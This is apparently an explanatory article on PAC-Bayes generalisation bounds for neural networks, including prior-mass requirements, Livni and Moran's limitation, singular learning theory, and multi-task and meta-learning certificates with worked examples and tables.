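For this to be at most a target G, the prior must satisfy

E_P[e^(−λr)] ≥ (1/δ) e^(−λG + λ²/(8m)).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4mG, where it equals e^(−2mG²)/δ. For a target of 1.5 per cent error, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, λ is 3,600 and the average must be at least 5.4 × 10^(−11). A predictor with a training error of 1 per cent contributes only e^(−36), or about 2 × 10^(−16), times its prior weight, so nearly all of the average must come from predictors with lower training error.

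Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a version that holds for every λ. For any α between 0 and 1, the prior must put a mass of at least αe^(−2mG²)/δ on predictors with a training error of at most G/(1−α). With α = 0.1, this is a mass of more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) on predictors with a training error below about 1.65 per cent. Their numerical calculations suggest that the prior must put ten times that mass on predictors with a training error below 1 per cent.

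Small as these masses are, a prior without information about the images falls far short of them. If a model labels each MNIST image at random, its chance of getting under 1.65 per cent error is less than 10^(−50,000). If the prior instead sorts the images perfectly into ten groups by digit and assigns the ten digits to them at random, the labels are all correct with probability 2.8 × 10^(−7), which is enough. If it sorts them into 20 pure clusters and labels each at random, all 20 labels must be right, and the probability drops to about 10^(−20), which is far too small.

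However, these thresholds depend heavily on using Catoni's linear bound, which has no fast rate. If the posterior is the prior restricted to predictors with no training errors, its KL divergence from the prior is the logarithm of one over those predictors' prior mass. The Seeger–Maurer bound then certifies an error of at most 1.5 per cent as long as the divergence is below 897 nats, which means a prior mass above about 10^(−390). A prior that labels 100 pure clusters at random would give a divergence of only 230 nats and an error bound of 0.4 per cent. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less mass, but they do not calculate how much less.

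I would not put much weight on the figure of 5.3 × 10^(−12). The theorem about the histogram matters more, and it also applies to the Seeger–Maurer bound. A prior that sorts 60,000 images into 100 pure clusters already contains most of what there is to learn about digits.

Large networks have no obvious prior of this kind. A very wide network with random Gaussian weights behaves like a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. As the number of layers grows, the network's output becomes insensitive to its input, and a prior over such functions gives a vacuous bound.

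### Published certificates and test-set bounds

The usual remedy is to train the prior on part of the data. For 14 published certificates of this type, Picard-Weibel and colleagues estimated the test-set bound for the prior alone, using the examples it had not seen. They assumed that its error on those examples equalled its reported test error. The table shows seven of the 14 cases, in per cent.

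| Dataset and network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound for the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Bioresponse | 31.8 | 29.1 |
| Electricity | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, prior trained on 50% | 29.0 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior trained on 70% | 16.7 | 15.6 |

The test-set bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases, all except Electricity. The CIFAR-10 calculations assumed 30,000 or 18,000 unseen images, but these splits of the 50,000 training images leave 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting this raises the test-set bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points.

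In these cases, the PAC-Bayes certificate is little more than a looser test-set bound, and it doesn't explain why the prior generalises. Lotfi and colleagues noticed the same pattern. They also found that with such a prior, their method chose very few adjustable parameters even for data that needed many, because the prior already accounted for most of the fit.

### An easy problem without a useful bound

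PAC-Bayes bounds can also fail where learning is easy. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) studies threshold classifiers, which label every whole number up to some k negative and every larger number positive. Suppose the true labels follow such a rule and the learner sets k to the largest negative example in its training data. It then errs only on numbers between its k and the true threshold. With m training examples, the probability that its error rate exceeds ε is at most e^(−εm). With 1,000 training examples, the error rate is therefore at most 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many numbers there are.

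The KL divergence, by contrast, depends on how many numbers there are. Suppose the inputs are uniform over the numbers from 1 to n, with the true threshold in the middle. With m examples, the learned k varies over a range of roughly n/m numbers, so even the best prior can give a typical k a weight of only about m/n. The divergence is then about ln(n/m), which is 2,300 nats for n = 10^1000 and m = 1,000. The Seeger–Maurer certificate in this case is 90 per cent.

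A learner could avoid this by rounding k to one of 100 evenly spaced values, which limits the divergence to 4.6 nats, but it would then do badly on a distribution concentrated between two neighbouring values. Livni and Moran prove that no learning algorithm avoids both problems on every distribution. For any algorithm, sample size and number N, there is a distribution, with labels that follow a threshold exactly, for which the probability that either the KL divergence exceeds N or the risk exceeds 1/4 is at least 1/16, whatever the prior.

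The proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that appear in any large enough structure. It yields a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples rather than on their values. On this set, a successful learner's predictions must switch from negative to positive, with a jump at one of the examples. If that example moves, the jump moves with it. Different samples therefore lead to very different posteriors, and no single prior can be close to most of them.

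According to NeurIPS's meta-review (2020), reviewers objected that Livni and Moran's paper used a loose bound and an unrealistic one-dimensional problem. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too, and that their result holds for any class that contains one-dimensional classifiers, such as the class of linear classifiers in many dimensions.

The theorem lets the prior depend on the distribution, but not on the sample. It also needs an enormous range of inputs, which Livni and Moran consider its biggest caveat. The sample size it requires grows only with log* n, where n is the number of possible inputs and log* n is how many times one must take the logarithm to bring n down to 1 or less. For n = 2^64, log* n is 5. With a uniform prior over all thresholds on 64-bit integers, the KL term is 44 nats, and 1,000 examples are enough to certify an error of at most 5 per cent.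 This bound is much looser than 0.3 per cent, but still useful.

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this limitation by relaxing the rule about the prior. They imagine a ghost sample of m more examples and pair each one with a training example. The prior may depend on all 2m examples, but not on which member of each pair was used for training. Thresholds can label 2m points in at most 2m + 1 ways, so a uniform prior over these labellings gives a divergence of at most ln(2m + 1), or 7.6 nats for 1,000 training examples, regardless of n. For a class of VC dimension d, a suitable learner has a divergence of at most about d ln(2m), which recovers the classical VC bounds. The explanation of why thresholds generalise is therefore also the classical one, that the class can label a sample in only a few ways.

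*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) describes another problem where most bounds based on KL divergence fail. A guarantee based on stability succeeds there because the learner's output changes little when one training example changes. A vacuous PAC-Bayes bound is therefore weak evidence that a model will generalise badly.

### What short descriptions explain

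The objection about data splitting does not apply to the description-length certificates of Lotfi and colleagues. The researchers fixed the code before training, so their certificate of 11.6 per cent on MNIST covers everything the network learned from the images. It also shows that networks with short descriptions can fit the real labels, which a test-set bound would not show.

They then varied the data and the networks to see how the bound changed. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a shorter description and a better bound than a fully connected network with the same 500,000 parameters. Convolutional networks exploit the relationships between neighbouring pixels. When the researchers shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network lost its advantage and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. On rotated digits, networks designed to handle rotations were more compressible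 than ordinary networks.

They also tested the common idea that networks generalise because gradient descent uses small random batches. Training on the full dataset at every step gave almost the same bounds: 11.2 per cent compared with 11.6 per cent on MNIST, and 75.3 per cent compared with 74.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. This suggests random batches aren't necessary for good generalisation.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues reply that such results support compression, rather than PAC-Bayes, as an explanation of generalisation. This seems right, although PAC-Bayes does convert description length into a guaranteed bound on error. The experiments are better evidence for an explanation than the tightness of any single bound, because they show that the bound changes with the structure of the data.

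*Position* tested these bounds and found that the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards the test error as the number of examples grew. The KL divergence hardly changed with the number of examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most of the bound therefore came from the compressed network's errors, while the original network makes almost none on its training data. The divergence stayed flat partly because the test fixed the number of adjustable parameters, which nearly fixes the description length. Lotfi and colleagues normally choose that number to suit the data. But the large training error is a real weakness. Lotfi and colleagues also concede that their bounds favour smaller models, whereas in practice larger ones tend to generalise better.

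*Position* prefers a bound based on the prior mass of the perfect predictors, which is the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. The 897-nat calculation above uses the same quantity. Nobody can measure it by drawing networks at random, so the calculation approximates the network by a Gaussian process. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and fell with test error as the training set grew. A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights gave nearly the same values for all three. So random weights can favour functions that suit real images, at least for these networks. However, the approximation leaves out the features a network learns during training, and it gives the same bound whichever optimiser is used.

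### Calculating the prior mass near good solutions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions, can be used to derive this prior mass mathematically. Wang and Yang (2026) use it in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* to bound the excess risk, the amount by which a predictor's risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class. Like Catoni's bound, theirs depends on an average over the prior, but it uses the excess risk instead of the training error. This average roughly measures the prior mass of predictors with an excess risk below 1/m.

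A small example shows why that mass can be large. Suppose a model predicts abx from an input x with mean square 1, the correct answer is always zero, and the prior draws a and b uniformly between −1 and 1. Under squared error, the excess risk is (ab)². It is below 0.0001 whenever ab is between −0.01 and 0.01. The prior probability of this is 0.056, because only one of the two numbers has to be small. If the excess risk were a² + b² instead, both would have to be small, and the probability would be only 0.00008.

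In an ordinary model with d parameters, the prior mass of predictors with excess risk below ε shrinks like ε^(d/2). In a singular model it shrinks like ε^κ, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is at most d/2 and can be much smaller. In the example with (ab)², κ is 1/2 although d/2 is 1. The number κ is known as the real log canonical threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, Wang and Yang's bound on the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times

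[ κ ln m + ln(2/δ) + C ] / m,

where C does not depend on m.

For networks with ReLU units, κ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function. Suppose that network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, for a total of 61 parameters. Then κ is at most 30.5, even if the learner trains a network with a million parameters. With 60,000 examples, κ ln m is at most 336, whereas replacing κ with half the larger network's parameter count would give 5.5 million. The extra parameters add many ways to represent the same function, so good solutions still have a substantial share of the prior probability.

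This result comes closer to explaining generalisation than a certificate does, because it derives the prior mass from the structure of the network. But it assumes that a smaller ReLU network represents the true function exactly, which nobody has established for photographs or text. It also applies to the Gibbs posterior rather than to networks trained in the ordinary way.

The formula also doesn't give a usable certificate, because Wang and Yang do not calculate C for neural networks. They give its order of magnitude for a simpler problem, filling in the missing entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix by writing it as a product of two thin matrices with inner dimension H. In that problem, κ can be far below half the number of parameters, H(d₁ + d₂)/2. But their upper estimate for C grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, which is more than the number of parameters. Unless the sample is extremely large,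 this term can outweigh the benefit of a small κ.

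## How does learning several tasks together tighten the bound?

Training a prior on part of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound. A prior can also be learned from related tasks. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning* (Lampert, 2025) gives the example of spam filters for many users, each of whom has labelled few messages and has their own preferences. The filters should still have a lot in common, and a PAC-Bayes bound can use this by letting the tasks share a prior learned from their data.

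Suppose there are T tasks with m examples each, so M = Tm examples in total. Task i has its own data distribution and posterior Q_i, with risk R_i and empirical risk r_i. The multi-task risk R̄ is the average of the R_i, and r̄ is the average of the r_i.

Lampert points out that if the learner bounds each task separately and averages the results, having more tasks brings no benefit, even if they are closely related. This is because each task's bound includes the full complexity term for its own posterior.

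### Paying for a learned prior

The usual bound requires a prior that doesn't depend on the sample, so the learner can't train a prior on all the tasks and then use it in that bound. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) solved this by treating the prior as a random variable. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a hyper-prior, a probability distribution over priors. After seeing the data from all the tasks, the learner chooses a hyper-posterior, another distribution over priors. If each prior is a Gaussian over network weights, for example, the hyper-prior could be a distribution over the Gaussian's centre.

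Now consider a list (P, h₁, …, h_T) that contains one prior and one predictor for each task. There are two ways to draw such a list:

- Before the data: draw P from the hyper-prior, then draw every h_i independently from P.
- After the data: draw P from the hyper-posterior, then draw each h_i from its task's posterior Q_i.

The first procedure defines a distribution over lists that doesn't depend on the data, so it can serve as the prior in an ordinary PAC-Bayes proof. The second defines the posterior. Under both procedures the probability of a list is a product, so the logarithm in the KL divergence is a sum:

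ln( hyper-posterior(P) / hyper-prior(P) ) + ln( Q₁(h₁)/P(h₁) ) + … + ln( Q_T(h_T)/P(h_T) ).

Averaging each term over lists drawn by the second procedure gives the total cost

K = KL(hyper-posterior || hyper-prior) + E_P[KL(Q₁||P)] + … + E_P[KL(Q_T||P)],

where E_P is the average over priors drawn from the hyper-posterior. The learner pays once for moving the shared prior, and then each task pays for the distance between its posterior and that prior. The random prior appears only in this cost. The predictions for task i still come from Q_i.

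The learner usually has to choose a distribution over priors rather than a single prior, a condition that *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) states explicitly. This is because picking one prior from a continuous family adds an infinite penalty to the bound, just as picking a single predictor does. If the list of candidate priors is finite, the learner can pick just one. Choosing among 1,000 equally weighted priors adds a penalty of 6.9 nats in total, however many tasks use the chosen prior.

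### From the cost to a bound

The rest of the proof resembles the one for Catoni's linear bound. Let φ be λ times the gap between the average risk and the average training error of the predictors in a list. For a fixed list, each task's sample is independent of the others, so the exponential average for all the tasks is the product of the averages for the individual tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits each factor to e^(λ²/(8T²m)), and the product of T such factors is e^(λ²/(8M)). This is the same limit as for a single task with M examples. After a union bound over values of λ, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all hyper-posteriors and all Q₁, …, Q_T at once,

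R̄ ≤ r̄ + √[ (K + ln(4M/δ) + 1) / (2M) ].

This standard-rate version comes from Zakerinia and Lampert's *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025). Pentina and Lampert's original bound fixed λ at T√m, which is usually far too small.

When all tasks have the same number of examples, there is also a counterpart of the Seeger–Maurer bound:

kl( r̄ | R̄ ) ≤ ( K + ln(2√M/δ) ) / M.

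A predictor's error rate can differ from task to task, so the M losses no longer behave like flips of a single coin. But the expected value of any convex function of the number of errors is at most what it would be for M flips of one coin with the average error rate, so Maurer's limit of 2√M still applies.

*From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) states this bound in terms of description lengths. The learner writes down the tasks' shared information only once, then uses it to describe each task's predictor. The shared information could be a set of features, a prototype that the learner modifies slightly for each task, or a short list of predictors from which it picks one for each task.

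### Twenty tasks with 100 examples each

Suppose a learner has 20 tasks with 100 examples each, an average training error of 0.05 and δ = 0.05. With a fixed prior, each posterior adds 30 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 600. With a learned prior, the hyper-posterior adds 100 nats once and each posterior adds 5, for a total of 200.

The logarithmic term is ln(2√2000/0.05) = 7.5 nats. The right-hand side of the kl bound is therefore 607.5/2,000 = 0.304 with the fixed prior and 207.5/2,000 = 0.104 with the learned one. Inverting the kl numerically gives certificates of 0.38 and 0.21 respectively, compared with 0.44 and 0.28 from the standard-rate bound.

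Pentina and Lampert's choice of λ would be 200 here, while the best value is about 1,800. With λ = 200, the penalty of 200 nats alone would add 1 to the training error, making the bound vacuous.

The table shows how the kl certificates change with the number of tasks if the other figures stay the same.

| Tasks | Cost, fixed prior (nats) | Cost, learned prior (nats) | Certificate, fixed prior | Certificate, learned prior |
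|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 110 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 600 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 600 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Learning a shared prior tightens the bound when there are more than four tasks, because it reduces the KL divergence by 25 nats per task and adds 100 nats only once. With the fixed prior, more tasks hardly help, because the total divergence grows as fast as the number of examples. With the learned prior, the bound approaches 0.15 as the number of tasks grows. It can't go lower without more examples per task or a prior even closer to the posteriors, because each task still contributes 5 nats for its 100 examples.

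### Where relatedness enters

The theorem assumes nothing about how the tasks are related. One could be spam filtering and another tumour diagnosis, as long as the learner draws predictors for both from the same family. The examples within a task must be independent draws from that task's distribution, and the samples for different tasks must be independent of one another. If the tasks have nothing in common, the bound still holds, but K is large.

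Gaussians show which kind of similarity reduces K. Let w_i be the centre of task i's posterior and c the average of these centres over the tasks. Let V be the average squared distance from the w_i to c. Every prior and posterior has noise level σ. With a fixed prior centred at w₀, the average cost per task is

( |c − w₀|² + V ) / (2σ²).

Each task pays for the distance from w₀ to c, although that distance is common to all of them. Now let the hyper-prior and hyper-posterior be Gaussian distributions over the prior's centre, with means w₀ and c and the same noise level s. For a model with d parameters, the one-off cost is |c − w₀|²/(2s²), and the average cost per task falls to

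( V + ds² ) / (2σ²).

The term ds² appears because the prior's centre is itself random. A smaller s reduces this term but raises the one-off cost.

The penalties in the worked example could arise from a model with ten parameters and σ = 1, where c is 7.25 from w₀, V is 7.35 and s is 0.513. The fixed prior's penalty is then 30 nats per task, while the learned prior's is 100 nats once and 5 per task. If the centres were instead scattered around w₀, with c = w₀ and V = 60, the fixed prior's penalty would still be 30 nats per task, but the learned prior's would be 31.3, so sharing would slightly worsen the bound. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on whether good predictors for the different tasks lie close together, which isn't guaranteed when the tasks seem similar to a person.

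### Guarantees for individual tasks

A limit on the average does not rule out a very high error rate on one task. With 20 tasks and an average risk of at most 0.21, one task could have an error rate of 100 per cent if the other 19 averaged at most 16.8 per cent. A hospital that shares a model with 19 others would want a guarantee for its own patients, which a bound on the average does not provide.

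Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, derive such a guarantee as a step towards a bound for future tasks. They apply a single-task bound to each task in turn, with a failure probability of δ_i, and obtain

R_i ≤ r_i + √[ ( KL(hyper-posterior || hyper-prior) + E_P[KL(Q_i||P)] + ln(m/δ_i) ) / (2(m−1)) ].

Each task's bound now includes the hyper-posterior's full KL term, divided by only that task's m examples. In the worked example, this raises the complexity term from an average of 10 nats per task to 105. If every task has a training error of 0.05 and we divide δ equally among the 20 tasks, the kl version of this bound limits each task's error to 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the fixed prior. The learned prior therefore makes the individual guarantees much worse, even though it nearly halves the bound on the average error.

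The learner can avoid this by training each task's prior on the other 19 tasks alone. That prior doesn't depend on the task's own sample, so the ordinary single-task bound applies and the hyper-posterior's term disappears. If each posterior is still 5 nats from its prior, the certificate is 0.25 for every task at once. However, the learner has to train 20 priors. With 100 tasks, each task's certificate would be slightly looser because it would get a smaller share of δ, while the certificate for the average would fall to 0.16.

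### When tasks have different numbers of examples

Real tasks rarely have equal amounts of data. If task i has m_i examples, the standard-rate bound for the average R̄ only needs M replaced with T·m_h, where m_h is the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, T/(1/m₁ + … + 1/m_T). Small tasks pull this mean down strongly. For two tasks with 10 and 1,000 examples, T·m_h is 39.6, although there are 1,010 examples in total. This is reasonable because half of the average depends on a task with only 10 examples.

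The fast-rate bound is harder to extend. Its proof requires a limit on the expected value of e^(c·kl(r̄|R̄)), where c is the sample size in the bound's denominator. Zakerinia and Lampert prove that no such limit exists if c is larger than T times the smallest sample size.

The two tasks with 10 and 1,000 examples show why. Suppose both predictors have the same very small error rate μ. The probability that the first predictor gets all ten of its examples wrong while the second makes no mistakes is about μ¹⁰. The average training error is then 1/2, and e^(c·kl(1/2|μ)) is about 2^(−c)·μ^(−c/2). Multiplying this by the probability gives a contribution of about 2^(−c)·μ^(10−c/2) to the expected value. If c is above 20, the exponent of μ is negative, and the contribution grows without limit as μ approaches zero. This can't happen with equal sample sizes, because every example has the same weight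 in the average.

The usual proof therefore gives a fast-rate bound with a denominator of at most T times the smallest sample size. Lampert writes in his slides that this "can't be right". If every task but one had unlimited data, this bound would not improve, but the standard-rate bound would.

### Weighting by task or by example

When tasks have different sample sizes, we must also choose which average risk to bound. Zakerinia and Lampert distinguish two. The task-weighted risk is the average R̄ used so far, in which every task counts equally. The example-weighted risk gives task i the weight m_i/M. If one task has 100 examples and a risk of 0.30, and another has 10,000 examples and a risk of 0.05, the task-weighted risk is 0.175 and the example-weighted risk is 0.052.

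If a company trains a model for each client and wants every client to be equally satisfied, the task-weighted risk is appropriate. If it wants to make as few mistakes as possible overall, and clients with more past data will also need more predictions, it should use the example-weighted risk. This gives small tasks less weight, so a low example-weighted certificate may hide poor results for the clients with the least data.

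The example-weighted risk has a simple fast-rate bound. Each of the M examples has weight 1/M, so the usual proof works and the kl bound for equal sample sizes holds unchanged. The bound's denominator is M, however small the smallest task is.

For the task-weighted risk, Zakerinia and Lampert avoid the problem by keeping a separate kl term for each task. Maurer's limit for task i alone is 2√m_i, and since the samples are independent, the limit for all tasks together is the product of these. With probability at least 1 − δ,

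m₁·kl(r₁|R₁) + … + m_T·kl(r_T|R_T) ≤ K + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√m₁) + … + ln(2√m_T).

If one task's sample grows while K and the other samples stay the same, the bound on that task's kl term shrinks towards zero at nearly the rate 1/m_i, even if the other samples are small. Applying Pinsker's inequality to this bound also gives a standard-rate bound with T·m_h in the denominator, up to logarithmic terms.

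The drawback is that the bound now has one logarithmic term for each task. In the worked example with 20 equal tasks, these terms add up to 60 nats instead of 4.5, and the certificate rises from 0.21 to 0.24. Zakerinia and Lampert also prove a version based on Catoni's tighter bound, which has no such terms but requires the learner to fix a constant for each task in advance.

### One constraint on many risks

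The new task-weighted bound is a single inequality with T unknown risks, R₁, …, R_T. The certificate is the largest average risk that satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds by numerical search. Zakerinia and Lampert illustrate this with two tasks that have 250 and 150 examples, a training error of 0.2 on each, a complexity term of 10 nats and δ = 0.05. The largest possible average is 0.35, compared with 0.37 from the standard-rate bound. It occurs at risks of about 0.30 and 0.39, with the higher risk on the smaller task because a given rise in that task's risk adds less to the total that the inequality limits.

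With several tasks, combining two bounds can give a tighter certificate than either bound alone. The kl and Catoni bounds rule out different combinations of task risks. If the learner splits δ between them so that both hold together, the true risks must satisfy both. The combination with the largest average risk under one bound may violate the other, so the largest average that satisfies both can be lower than either certificate. With a single task, each bound is an upper limit on one number, so combining them gives only the smaller of the two limits. In the two-task example, the gain from combining the bounds was small.

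### Results on product data and images

Zakerinia and Lampert tested the bounds on MDPR, a dataset with 953 product tasks. Each task is a two-class problem with 25 input features and between 102 and 22,530 training examples (mean 2,450, harmonic mean 860). They trained a linear classifier with Gaussian noise for each task and penalised its distance from a shared centre. To see how the bounds behave at lower training errors, they also made easier versions of the data by adding a small multiple η of the correct label to every feature.

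The table gives the results in per cent, at δ = 0.05.

| Weighting | η | Training error | Standard-rate bound | New fast-rate bound (kl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By task | 0 | 21.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 |
| By task | 0.06 | 6.4 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| By task | 0.10 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 13.6 |
| By example | 0 | 15.2 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| By example | 0.06 | 6.3 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| By example | 0.10 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 5.9 |

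On the original data, the new task-weighted bound improves on the standard-rate bound by less than one percentage point. The gains are larger on versions of the data whose features partly reveal the answer, so they show how the bound behaves when training error is low rather than how well it works on real product data. The fast-rate bound based on the smallest task is much worse than both, at 71.0 per cent on the original data and 45.5 per cent on the easiest version.

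The standard-rate figures imply a total K of about 50,000 nats, or 52 per task. The extra logarithmic terms in the new bound add only 4 or 5 nats per task, so they loosen it only slightly here. But because K is so large, the joint inequality places almost no limit on the error rate for any single product. If the other tasks used none of the 50,000 nats, it would allow an error rate above 90 per cent even for the largest task, which has 22,530 examples, and any error rate below 100 per cent for a task with 102 examples.

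The second experiment used split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into tasks of unequal size, each with three of the ten classes. The model was a vision transformer with about 5.5 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, and the tasks shared a small learned subspace of its weights. Because the prior was based on description length, the certificates cover fixed networks. The task-weighted certificates were as follows.

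| Bound | Split-CIFAR10 | Split-CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rate | 0.307 | 0.595 |
| Fast rate, based on the smallest task | 0.347 | 0.616 |
| New fast rate, kl version | 0.272 | 0.591 |
| New fast rate, Catoni version | 0.271 | 0.591 |
| Both new versions combined | 0.270 | 0.591 |

Nearly all of the improvement from 0.307 to 0.270 comes from the fast rate, and combining the two versions adds only 0.001. For the example-weighted risk, the certificate fell from 0.300 to 0.262. On split-CIFAR100, where each task has ten of the 100 classes, the training errors were too large for the fast rate to make much difference. All the bounds in this comparison apply to the same jointly trained networks, so the improvement comes from better formulas and doesn't measure how much the networks gained from sharing.

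## How tight are the bounds for deep networks trained on several tasks?

The product classifiers in the previous section had 26 weights each. For deep networks, a Gaussian prior over all the weights adds a term to the bound for every weight in every task. *Deep Multi-Task Learning Has Low Amortized Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) reports that earlier bounds of this kind were vacuous by several orders of magnitude. This paper, another version of the one cited in the previous section for its description-length bound, contains the first informative bounds for deep multi-task networks. Its method restricts all the networks to a small shared subspace and encodes them jointly. Zakerinia and Lampert later used this method for the vision transformer results at the end of the previous section.

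### Learning the subspace from all the tasks

In the single-task method, a network's weights are θ₀ + Aw, where A is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of learned numbers. Because the directions in A are random, a network usually needs hundreds of them to fit its data well. With several tasks, the learner can use all the data to find a few good directions for every task to share.

A direction in the space of all weights has as many entries as the network has weights, so describing it freely would take far too many bits. Zakerinia and colleagues therefore learn each direction inside its own random subspace. Direction j is A_j v_j, where A_j is a fixed random matrix and v_j is a list of l learned numbers. The k directions form the columns of a matrix B, and the weights for task i are

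θ_i = θ₀ + Bα_i, with B = [A₁v₁, …, A_k v_k].

The shared part has lk numbers, and each task adds the k numbers in α_i. T tasks therefore need lk + Tk numbers, an average of lk/T + k per task, which Zakerinia and colleagues call the amortised intrinsic dimension. Gradient descent adjusts the shared and task-specific numbers together.

One of their benchmarks has 30 tasks with 2,000 MNIST digits each. In each task, 200 pixels are shuffled in the same way across all images. The convolutional network has 21,840 weights. They compared methods by the smallest dimension that reached 90 per cent of the average accuracy of ordinary networks trained separately on each task, a target of 85 per cent here. Each network needed 400 numbers when trained alone, or 12,000 for all 30. Training the networks together took ten directions with 65 numbers each, plus ten numbers per task, for a total of 650 + 300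 = 950 numbers, or about 32 per task.

If l and k stayed the same, 100 tasks would need only 16.5 numbers each, and adding more tasks could never bring this below 10. In an experiment with 10 to 100 tasks and 600 images per task, the number needed per task did fall as tasks were added.

The table gives the results for all the benchmarks. Each Folktables task is to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold, using census data from a different region. Products is the product-review data from the previous section. The split-CIFAR tasks again have three classes each for CIFAR-10 and ten each for CIFAR-100. The figures for the vision transformer come from Lampert's slides.

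| Dataset and network | Tasks × examples | Weights | Numbers per task, alone | Numbers per task, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 30 × 2,000 | 21,840 | 400 | 32 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 30 × 2,000 | 21,840 | 300 | 167 |
| Folktables | 60 × 900 | 11,810 | 50 | 10 |
| Products | 60 × 2,000 | 13,730 | 50 | 10 |
| split-CIFAR10, convolutional | 100 × 453 | 121,182 | 200 | 12 |
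| split-CIFAR10, vision transformer | 30 × 1,248 | 5,526,346 | 200 | 27 |
| split-CIFAR100, convolutional | 100 × 450 | 128,832 | 1,500 | 36 |
| split-CIFAR100, vision transformer | 30 × 1,250 | 5,543,716 | 550 | 100 |

Sharing helps least when the tasks permute the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 in one task and 1 in another. The networks then needed 50 directions, more than the number of tasks. Zakerinia and colleagues note that all these figures are only upper limits on what the tasks require, since a different way of sharing might need fewer numbers.

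### One code for all the networks

As in the single-task method, Zakerinia and colleagues round the learned numbers to a few values and store them with arithmetic coding. They use one list of values (a codebook) for the shared numbers and another for the task-specific ones.

They encode the task-specific numbers of all the tasks together. Their example is Folktables, where 60 networks with five numbers each give 300 numbers. The codebook has ten values of 16 bits, which takes 160 bits. Recording how often each value occurs takes another 90 bits, and the arithmetic code itself takes 874. The total is 1,124 bits, or 18.7 per task. Encoding the tasks separately would take 43.2 bits per task, largely because information such as the frequencies would have to be stored again for every five numbers. (The Folktables certificate below rests on a task-specific code of only 686 bits, so the example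 probably comes from a different training run.)

The hyper-prior bound in the previous section doesn't allow for this saving, because its cost K contains a separate KL divergence for each task. Zakerinia and colleagues instead apply a union bound to whole lists of T networks. A list whose shared part takes b₀ bits and whose task-specific part takes b₁ bits gets a share 2^(−b₀−b₁) of the failure probability δ. As long as no code word is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every list then satisfies

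kl( r̄ | R̄ ) ≤ [ (b₀ + b₁) ln 2 + ln(2√M/δ) ] / M.

For the MNIST tasks with shuffled pixels, b₀ is 2,323 bits and b₁ is 508 bits, a total of 1,962 nats. At δ = 0.05 the logarithmic term adds 9 nats, and dividing by 60,000 examples gives 0.033. The average training error is 0.101, so inverting the kl gives a certificate of 0.195, close to the published 0.196. Storing 950 numbers at 32 bits each would take 30,400 bits and raise the certificate to 0.49 at the same training error. Coarse rounding therefore makes the certificate much tighter, but the guarantee covers only the rounded networks.

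### The certificates

The next table compares separate and joint training. Its second column gives the error rate of guessing uniformly among the classes. Zakerinia and colleagues do not state δ, but using the kl formula to recalculate several single-task certificates from their code lengths gives values close to the published ones. The comparison therefore uses the same kind of bound for separate and joint training.

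| Dataset and network | Guessing | Bits per task, alone | Bits per task, together | Certificate, alone | Certificate, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 0.90 | 855 | 94 | 0.612 | 0.196 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 0.90 | 854 | 656 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Folktables | 0.50 | 213 | 38 | 0.566 | 0.388 |
| Products | 0.50 | 216 | 39 | 0.332 | 0.203 |
| split-CIFAR10, convolutional | 0.67 | 543 | 65 | 0.874 | 0.527 |
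| split-CIFAR10, vision transformer | 0.67 | 861 | 162 | 0.660 | 0.280 |
| split-CIFAR100, convolutional | 0.90 | 542 | 76 | 0.994 | 0.830 |
| split-CIFAR100, vision transformer | 0.90 | 1,843 | 549 | 0.905 | 0.658 |

All the single-task certificates are below 1, so none is vacuous in the strict sense. But four of them are worse than guessing, and the one for the vision transformer on split-CIFAR10 is barely better. All the multi-task certificates are better than guessing.

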